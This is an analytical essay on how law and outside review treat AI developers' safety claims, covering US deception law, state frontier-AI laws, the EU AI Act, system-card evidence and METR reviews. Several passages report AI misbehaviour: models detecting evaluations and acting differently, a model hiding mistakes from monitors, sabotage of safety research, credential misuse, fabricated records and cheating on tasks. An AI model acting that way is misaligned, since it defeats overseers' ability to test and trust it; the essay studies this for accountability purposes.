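Bovens's definition of accountability is broader than this view, because it includes voluntary explanations and bad publicity. Anthropic answered Obsolete's criticism about ASL-4, but it was free to ignore the criticism, and it faced no penalty for a bad answer. A large customer could make a claim binding by writing it into a contract. But developers' standard terms usually offer their services "as is", and a person harmed by an attacker who used the model has no contract with the developer.

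### How deception law treats a qualified claim

Even a voluntary statement can have legal consequences if it deceives customers. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices, and the states have similar laws. The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) defines a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

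Regulators and courts consider the overall impression a claim gives as well as its literal meaning, so deception law can cover assurances that a company only implied. The developer that gave its model forty hacking tasks wrote "our tests found no serious risk". A hospital's IT manager could reasonably understand this to mean that the company had looked properly for serious risks. If all forty tasks were easy and unlike real attacks, the FTC could argue that the sentence was misleading even though it was literally true. Under a companion policy from 1984, a company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it.

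When a company addresses a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. A security researcher may notice a technical caveat in a system card that an ordinary chatbot user would miss, so the same text could mislead only the user.

Vague praise usually creates no legal liability, because reasonable people don't rely on it. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." could not support a lawsuit on its own. The slogan became misleading when Papa John's used it alongside specific comparisons of sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had not shown that the message was material to customers' choices. The case concerned a law that lets competitors sue over advertising, but consumer law treats vague praise similarly.

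"We care deeply about safety" would probably count as vague praise. "Very low risk" is harder to classify because it is an opinion, but readers may assume that the company has evidence for it. Under the FTC's policy, an opinion can be deceptive if it misrepresents the basis for that opinion. A company that called a risk very low while ignoring alarming results could not defend the claim as only an opinion.

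A disclaimer does not always correct a misleading headline. The FTC's policy statement warns that accurate text may not be enough, because reasonable readers may glance only at the headline. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company had mailed small cheques that looked like refunds or rebates. The fine print explained that anyone who cashed one was signing up for paid internet access. The court held that the mailing could still mislead people.

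A developer would face the same problem if it called a model "secure enough for your hospital" on its launch page and stated on page 90 of the system card that no test had covered hospital systems. It could avoid the problem by putting the limitation beside the claim.

Deception law has weaknesses as a way of policing safety claims. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order instead, and the company can be fined if it breaks that order. State officials sometimes have more power. According to the National Law Review, New York's attorney general can now act on a single deceptive practice. But these laws mainly protect people who buy or use a product. They do much less for an attacker's victims, because those victims were not misled into buying anything.

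### The Pieces Technologies settlement

In September 2024, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' records for staff at four or more major Texas hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000, meaning its summaries almost never contained serious fabrications. Paxton's office said its investigation found that the company's accuracy figures were likely inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

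An outsider can test such a figure. Suppose a reviewer checks 10,000 summaries and finds two severe errors. If the advertised rate were true, the reviewer would expect at most 0.1 errors, and the chance of finding two or more would be about 0.5%, assuming errors are independent. Two errors would therefore be strong evidence against the claim.

A regulator could also ask what evidence Pieces had when it published the figure. If a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors, it can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error. If it checked only 10,000 and found none, it could only support a rate below about 30 in 100,000.

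Neither calculation could disprove the sentence "our summaries may occasionally contain serious errors", because finding either two errors or two hundred would confirm it. A regulator could challenge it only by showing that the company knew errors were common and used "occasionally" to hide this.

The settlement is weak evidence that the advertised rate was false, because no court ruled on it and Pieces denied wrongdoing. Pieces also paid no fine. It agreed that if it kept advertising accuracy figures, it would explain what they meant and how it calculated them. It also agreed to tell customers about known or reasonably knowable harmful uses of its products. The first condition improves the figures a company publishes, but another company might decide it is safer to publish none. The second condition partly addresses this problem, since it applies even if no figures are published.

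### California's SB 53

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, imposes duties whether or not a customer was misled. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million.

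A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside reviewers and risks from models used inside the company. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may meet this legal obligation with a system card, a document that companies once published by choice.

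SB 53 also forbids a developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The text does not distinguish between understating a risk and exaggerating it.

SB 53 can punish misleading claims and careless false ones, but it does not punish a company merely for being wrong, because it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Both conditions must hold, so a company that honestly believed a model was harmless but had hardly tested it would not be exempt. If the company had tested the model carefully and later turned out to be wrong, the exception would probably protect it.

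The rule that a large developer must comply with its own framework is stricter in one respect, because the good-faith exception covers only statements. A developer that fails to comply can be fined, and an honest mistake is not an automatic defence. A company that promised in its framework to run a certain test before release and forgot would have broken the law, even if the model was harmless.

The penalty for each violation depends on its severity and cannot exceed $1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments lowered the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that breaks the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk faces no fine under this law.

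Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53. A lawsuit may worry a company more than the penalty, because the attorney general could demand internal documents and question staff under oath. The law helps preserve evidence by requiring developers to keep redacted information for five years. It also protects certain employees who report violations.

The definition of catastrophic risk leaves much of a typical system card outside the ban. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The ban would not cover a false claim about bias, and it might not cover one about the danger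 of a break-in at a single hospital. Deception law would still apply to such claims if they were made to customers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's law. The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) contains the same ban on materially false or misleading statements, with the same good-faith exception. But California requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic in its framework, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. New York's wording could help the attorney general argue that an overly general framework does not comply.

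New York also penalizes large developers that break their own frameworks. Under the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original limits were $10 million and $30 million. Private citizens and companies cannot sue under the act, and a developer accused of causing a disaster may still argue that someone else was responsible.

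On 7 July 2026, Illinois went further by enacting SB 315, which will require annual outside audits. The bill passed the state's Senate 52 to 5 and its House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to an earlier California State Assembly analysis, but legislators dropped the requirement. New York also dropped an audit requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

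The Illinois audits begin in 2028, along with the duty to publish and follow a framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to unredacted versions of the published documents and to whatever else it reasonably needs. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

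The auditor determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the law that contains most of these duties. Because that section includes the ban on false or misleading statements, the auditor would have to consider the company's public claims as well as its internal procedures. The auditor could compare a sentence in a system card with the full test record, which a customer could not do. But developers may require auditors to work on their premises and restrict their note-taking.

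According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York. The firm also expects a shortage of suitable auditors at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and AI researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

### The European rules

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classifies the most capable general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties concern the provider's conduct, so a provider could violate them without making any public claim.

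The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) describes one way to comply. A company that signs its safety chapter agrees to send the European Commission's AI Office a framework and a model report. The report must justify the company's conclusion that the risks are acceptable and identify foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For example, a company that called a risk acceptable because its filters blocked nearly all dangerous requests might have to say that a widely available jailbreak would invalidate its justification. If such a jailbreak appeared, the AI Office could ask the company how it was responding.

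The Code's model report is more precise than many published caveats, but the AI Office receives the full version and the public may get only a summary. Signing the Code is also voluntary. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign are still bound by the duties in the AI Act and have to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

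Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. This comes closest to a penalty for being wrong, but the Commission would still have to show intent or negligence.

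The laws differ most in how they treat a company's own policy and in how much they can cost it:

| Law | Wrong despite reasonable care | Misleading | Departing from its own policy | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Not punished | Punished if material and about catastrophic risk or the framework | Punished | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not punished | As in California | Punished | $1 million, then $3 million |
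| Illinois SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Not punished | As in California | Punished once the framework duty begins | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Not punished | Punished in answers to the Commission's formal requests | Not punished as such, but may help show a breach of the act | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

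Both the accord and the Illinois law provide for an outside auditor. A company that backed out of the audit would risk a lawsuit from the attorney general under the Illinois law, and embarrassment and the government's displeasure under the accord. That displeasure may matter a great deal to a company that wants federal contracts. An angry president could put more pressure on companies than a $1 million fine, but that pressure depends on who is president and what he cares about.

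A voluntary promise can also become enforceable indirectly. If a signatory falsely told customers that it followed the accord, a regulator could treat the statement as deceptive. If a signatory wrote the accord's controls into its published framework and then ignored them, California could penalize it.

### Whether these laws reward vague promises

If a company can be punished for breaking its framework, its lawyers have a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". For example, OpenAI's clause about adjusting its requirements would let it relax safeguards under certain conditions without breaking its own policy.

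The ban on misleading statements could also discourage companies from talking about danger. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that companies have "an incentive" to avoid discussing catastrophic risk because any statement might be judged misleading. They might be safer saying nothing in interviews or blog posts. This resembles Karnofsky's worry about punishing frankness, except that a court would impose the penalty.

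Supporters of the laws can fairly reply that a large developer in California cannot stay silent, because it must publish a framework and summaries of its risk assessments. The good-faith exception also protects frank statements that the company had reason to believe. A researcher who says in an interview that a model might be dangerous has little to fear from SB 53 if the test results support that concern. But companies are often more cautious than the law requires, and the law does not require them to give interviews.

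The three state laws only partly address vague promises. All require a framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds, and New York's requires detail, so a one-page statement of good intentions should not satisfy them. But none sets a minimum level of precision for a threshold. A company could promise to strengthen its safeguards when a model provides "significant" help to an attacker, and later argue that the help was not significant.

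Anthropic gave up its implied commitment to pause development in February 2026, weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing is poor evidence of this effect, because Karnofsky had begun promoting the change before California enacted the law. To measure the effect, researchers could compare how often companies used firm commitments before and after the laws, and whether companies the laws don't cover changed their wording in the same way.

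### Whether companies can set themselves an easy standard

A company that writes its own standard can also make it easy to meet. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and no official has to approve the justification. The law may then punish a company that breaks a demanding promise but not a rival that keeps a much weaker one.

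Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes Illinois's approach as independent verification, rather than relying only on developers' own documents. This addresses companies that misrepresent what they do, but it does much less about a company that sets a dangerously high threshold and follows it. The auditor checks compliance with the law and may recommend better compliance procedures, but has no power under the law to demand a lower threshold.

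The standard a company sets in its framework is subject to some outside limits. The state laws require companies to describe in their frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. This requirement would matter more if those standards became more specific. New York's new AI office can make rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements. The Commission has more direct power, because it can find that a company failed to reduce a systemic risk adequately even if the company did everything it promised in its framework.

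Karnofsky's case for flexible rules supports letting companies choose their own tests. It is a weaker argument for letting them decide how much danger to accept, because the people who would face that danger have no say in the decision.

A company's own standard would matter even more if publishing it protected the company from lawsuits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill introduced in February, would free a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Someone harmed by a developer's ordinary carelessness could then lose the right to compensation because the developer had published those documents.

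## Whether the published evidence supports the stated conclusions

Before a regulator can call a safety claim misleading, someone has to determine whether the developer's evidence supported it. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, suggests asking what a company claims, what it actually tested, and whether the two match. Several groups have tried to answer such questions mainly or entirely from what companies publish.

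### The gap in 2025

Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, compared the test results in reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic with the conclusions the companies drew from them. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI still concluded that o3 was below its threshold, without explaining why or what score would have led it to a different conclusion.

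Google DeepMind reported six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro but didn't state what result would have raised concern. Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests of Claude Sonnet 4, but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests determined its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also thought that the companies were underestimating their models. On one set of AI research tasks, a Claude model scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests but had scored 0.51 in METR's earlier ones. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable. Google DeepMind raised its model's score on another test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by allowing several attempts.

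He admitted to cherry-picking these examples, because the companies published too little for a systematic study. His criticism also shows only that the explanations were missing. OpenAI may have had good reasons to think o3 was below the threshold but not published them.

Companies that published less gave reviewers less to criticise. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, counted the pages on severe risks in each developer's report. Anthropic had 36 for Claude 4, OpenAI 16 for o3, Google DeepMind 8 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta 1 for Llama 4. The institute found no model card for xAI's Grok 3, and nothing about safety evaluations in the report on DeepSeek's R1.

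### Thresholds that readers can't apply

Readers can't judge whether a score supports "below the threshold" without knowing where the threshold is, which the safety framework should explain. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, rated the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

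Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, of the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, which was also the median, followed by xAI and NVIDIA (16%), Magic (11%), Naver (10%) and Cohere (8%). A company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would have scored 54%, so the low scores are partly due to companies not doing things that others already do.

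All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. None showed that its safeguards were strong enough for its own thresholds.

xAI's framework is a clear example of what a reader loses. According to Stelling and colleagues, a draft contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for hacking. The final version, published the following month, no longer contained them. Someone with the draft could have compared Grok 4's scores with a number and asked xAI to explain itself. Under the final version, there was no number to compare them with.

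The study has several weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for a precise threshold that is far too high. They assessed only the frameworks, so a company with careful staff but a thin policy would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. The top score went to a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced.

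### Tracing claims back to their evidence

In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues analysed OpenAI's 60-page system card for GPT-5. Two of the researchers collected 74 claims from the card, and a third expert helped them settle disagreements. They then inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed intended to satisfy, such as producing fewer false statements than earlier models.

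The evidence was very uneven. Chemical and biological capabilities accounted for 29 of the 74 claims, and fairness for one. On fairness, OpenAI reported the model's results on a bias test called BBQ but did not define fairness, so readers could not tell whether the score was good enough. On users' emotional dependence on the model, the card described an intention to do research, which no test result could confirm or contradict.

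Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with its predecessors. Readers can check these comparisons if the company publishes both scores, but being safer than an earlier model doesn't show that GPT-5 is safe enough.

For the chemical and biological claims, Khuu and colleagues drew a diagram linking each piece of evidence to the conclusion it supported. Half of the evidence concerned safeguards. OpenAI's card discussed chemistry and biology together, but the diagram showed that the argument about chemistry relied on one threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the argument about biology had three additional lines of support. If the safeguards failed, OpenAI would have only the threshold assessment to support its claim about chemistry.

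Khuu and colleagues say that their results do not extend to other cards, although an earlier, smaller analysis of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had similar results. They also reconstructed the requirements themselves, and at least one does not match OpenAI's argument well. They write that GPT-5 should have "little to no" chemical or biological capability, whereas OpenAI treated its thinking model as High because it could not rule out such a capability. This looks like the researchers' mistake, but they spent about ten hours in meetings on the card, and OpenAI never set out its argument step by step. A reader who spent only an afternoon on the card would probably do worse at reconstructing the argument.

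### Headlines and results in Anthropic's 2026 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares Anthropic's card for the two models with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

They found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, large computing budgets or settings that the public cannot use. They found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. Anthropic did better than both at comparing its models with competitors' and at disclosing contamination, which is when a model has seen test material during training. However, it had stopped publishing some of the contamination details it used to give.

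The safety results raise a different problem, because Anthropic did publish the evidence. Its card included tests by UK AISI in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling the risk of self-harm and at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Simula's researchers say that Anthropic placed these results under a reassuring headline, and call this the clearest sign of a model being presented as better than the evidence shows. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

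A careful reader could therefore draw a conclusion from the evidence in this case, but it would be more pessimistic than the headline. The "seven times" figure is also incomplete without a starting rate. A rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% are both sevenfold, but a company should respond to them very differently.

Simula also criticises a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without telling the user. The safeguard may reduce misuse, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check claims about the model. Someone who tested the public model for a dangerous skill might get a low score because of the safeguard and treat that as evidence for a claim about the model itself.

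Simula's comparison covers five Anthropic cards, so its researchers had more opportunity to notice changes at Anthropic than at its competitors. They assessed the documents and did not test the models.

### Whether newer cards explain more

Some of the published evidence supports the stated conclusions. OpenAI's account of how it set a biology threshold for GPT-6 Astra provides much of what Stein-Perlman had asked for a year earlier. Counting Astra's refusals as correct answers on a laboratory test also guarded against underestimating the model.

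Precautionary classification has also removed part of the problem. With o3, OpenAI had to argue that strong biology scores did not amount to a dangerous capability. Since ChatGPT agent, it has applied its High safeguards to several models without having to make that argument. But it still faces the same difficulty when it has to explain why a model falls short of the Critical threshold, and when it claims that the High safeguards are sufficient.

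There is less evidence on other developers. Google DeepMind's separate report on Gemini 3 Pro at least explains its thresholds. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute praised Anthropic's tests of autonomous research and deceptive scheming for bringing out what the models could do, one of the areas Stein-Perlman criticized. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with the STREAM standard and still called for more transparency where developers' reporting was limited.

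The newer cards rarely give a reason to believe that the danger begins at the test's threshold. A reader can confirm that Astra's score of 0.40 is below OpenAI's preliminary threshold of 0.60, but must take on trust that a model scoring 0.55 would also lack the dangerous capability.

### What the indexes measure

Two regular indexes cover more companies, but they don't only grade whether the evidence supports the conclusions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects on society. The average score was 40 out of 100, a significant decline from the year before, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The previous average was 58, but the index has since added companies, so the two averages cover different groups.

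xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that they shared no information about the risks of their models or what they did to reduce them. For these two, a reader had no evidence from which to draw a conclusion.

A company's score may also depend on whether it submitted its own report. In Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the index team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The models the index covered, such as o3, Claude 4 and Llama 4, all have successors. More importantly, a company could earn points for fully describing a weak test.

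In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored considerably better than the rest, possibly because business customers ask more questions. The gap was widest in what companies disclosed about the resources behind a model, including its training data. A reader who knows nothing about that data cannot judge whether it included the questions on a test.

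The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) assesses safety more directly. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind C, Meta D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D-. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

Five of the nine companies also appear in the framework study by Stelling and colleagues. The last three columns are the institute's grades.

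| Developer | Framework score, Stelling and colleagues | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | 16% | D- | D | D |

The risk assessment grade is the most relevant, because it covers tests for dangerous capabilities, how hard the testers tried to bring those capabilities out, and outside review. No company scored above C+. The top three companies got higher grades for sharing information than for assessing risk, so the reviewers seem to have thought better of their openness than of their testing. But information sharing also covers whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, neither of which makes a test result more convincing.

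The index is also based partly on that survey, not only on published documents. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* names Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as the companies that did not reply, which may have lowered their scores. Mistral said that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, which users can download and modify. Outsiders can run their own tests on such models, but the developer should still report its own. The reviewers chose their own weights and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the reviewers disagreed.

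### What a test with no failures supports

None of these scores tells a reader how much to infer from one particular result. For that, it helps to work through an example.

Suppose a developer gives a model 300 simulated office tasks, looks for cases in which the model deletes files without permission, and reports that it "observed no failures". Let *p* be the model's true failure rate on such tasks. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

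(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The test is therefore good evidence against failure rates above about 1%, but it does little to narrow down the true rate below that. At 1%, the model would delete files about 100 times in 10,000 uses. A model that failed once in 1,000 uses would complete the test without a failure 74% of the time. The developer would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to lower the bound to one failure in 10,000.

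The calculation assumes that each run adds new information. A developer could also reach 300 runs by running ten tasks 30 times each. If the model always succeeds or always fails at a given task, the repetitions add nothing, so the developer has in effect run ten tests and the upper bound is about 26%.

The bound also holds only if the developer noticed every failure. If the monitoring software catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 2%. If it catches only 11%, roughly the share OpenAI's monitor caught when Astra hid its mistakes, the bound rises to about 9%.

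An upper bound on the rate of malicious runs applies only to the conditions tested. When Astra was told not to use the internet, UK AISI found 2 malicious runs in 500, which gives an upper bound of about 1.3%, but it found a rate of 12% without that instruction.

### If the model recognises the test

Suppose the model in the office example suspects a test in 80% of the 300 runs and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 60 runs are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and no failures in 60 runs gives an upper bound of about 4.9% on its failure rate in that case.

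If the model suspects a test in only 5% of ordinary uses, its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.95 × 4.9%, or about 4.6%. That would be about 460 failures in 10,000 uses, and the developer's statement about 300 runs would still be true. If the model recognised all 300 runs as tests, the result would set no upper limit on its failure rate in ordinary use.

The assumed percentages are close to what OpenAI has measured. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar cases from real use of Codex. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being evaluated in their reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

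But all six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. What a model thought the test was for mattered more than whether it noticed it was being tested. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because some of them took the warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

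A model that recognizes it is being tested can look better or worse than it is, so a reader cannot correct for this by adding a safety margin in one direction. Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test is not enough either. Anthropic warned in its 2026 risk report that models may be aware of evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

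Some models could already often tell tests from real use in 2025. Researchers asked nine models to distinguish records of the two, scoring them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95 on records of agents at work, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The models also tended to mistake real use for tests, which may explain some of their suspicion in ordinary use.

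One response is to look for failures more aggressively, as OpenAI now does by having AI agents search its models for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these agents found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Such a search can refute a claim that a model never does something. But РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) explains that the results depend on the agents' access and resources, and do not show how often the problem occurs in real use. Estimating *p* still requires a sample of ordinary work.

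### What a card would have to publish

For a reader to calculate a bound and judge whether it applies to real use, the developer would have to publish:

- the number of runs, the number of different tasks and how often it repeated each one
- how it chose the tasks and which real uses they represent
- what counted as a failure, how many it found, and what share of planted failures its monitors caught
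- the model version, the instructions, the active safeguards and any runs it left out
- how often the model showed signs of suspecting a test, both in the test and in ordinary use

Developers could disclose all of this without publishing a dangerous prompt, so the usual argument for secrecy doesn't justify leaving it out. OpenAI has already published part of the last item for Astra.

With these details, a reader could infer from "no failures in 300 runs" that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100 under these conditions. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, the reader would also need a limit on how many failures the company would accept, and the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored mostly don't set one.

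The published evidence is strongest when a developer concludes that a model has a dangerous capability. A reader can follow OpenAI's reasoning from Astra's working browser attack to its Critical rating in cybersecurity without knowing how many other attempts failed. The evidence is much weaker for the conclusions companies usually want to reach, that a model lacks a capability or that its safeguards are sufficient. The better cards let a reader check the arithmetic and dispute the threshold, but the reader mostly has to trust the company's judgement that the results support the conclusion. The company may have good unpublished reasons, but only someone with access to its private files can check them.

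## What outside reviewers found when companies gave them access

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments, each based partly on material the company kept private. Most of the evidence on outside review concerns Anthropic because it gave METR access to these arguments and let METR publish detailed criticism.

Reviews of this kind are new. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which METR described its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies as informal pilots. The companies had given METR some non-public access and free computing credits, but there were no formal arrangements yet.

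### A checklist that exposed a mistake

METR reviewed the claim by Bowman and colleagues that Claude Opus 4 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft report and a draft of its internal review on 20 August 2025. Anthropic also shared sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour and the evidence it had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below the ASL-4 threshold for autonomy.

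METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR's conclusions would depend on. One was that Anthropic had not penalised the model during training for writing about misbehaviour in its chain of thought. Such penalties can make the chain of thought less useful to monitors.

Anthropic first indicated that any such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that it may not have been, and revised parts of its report. Readers of the published report could not have caught this error, and Anthropic might have missed it too if METR had not asked.

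METR also wanted to compare the checklist answers with the accounts of employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's. METR could not publish the checklist answers, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more effective computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

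METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. It disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Noticing a test, or deciding not to mention a goal, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. METR thought this unlikely to create much risk in a model as limited as Opus 4, but the possibility made Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour less reassuring.

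An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had changed its report in response. Anthropic also added a description of some information it was withholding about the differences between Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.1. METR relied on that information when it agreed that the conclusion applied to both models, so the public cannot check this part of its review.

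### Weak support for a "very low" rating

Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. METR read the unredacted report, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In March, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* also called several of the claims supporting that rating weak.

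METR was uncertain about one of Anthropic's four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests. The tests relied on artificial scenarios, which METR expected the model to be able to recognise. In its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough, because METR used different software for the two models and did not look for cheating in quite the same way.

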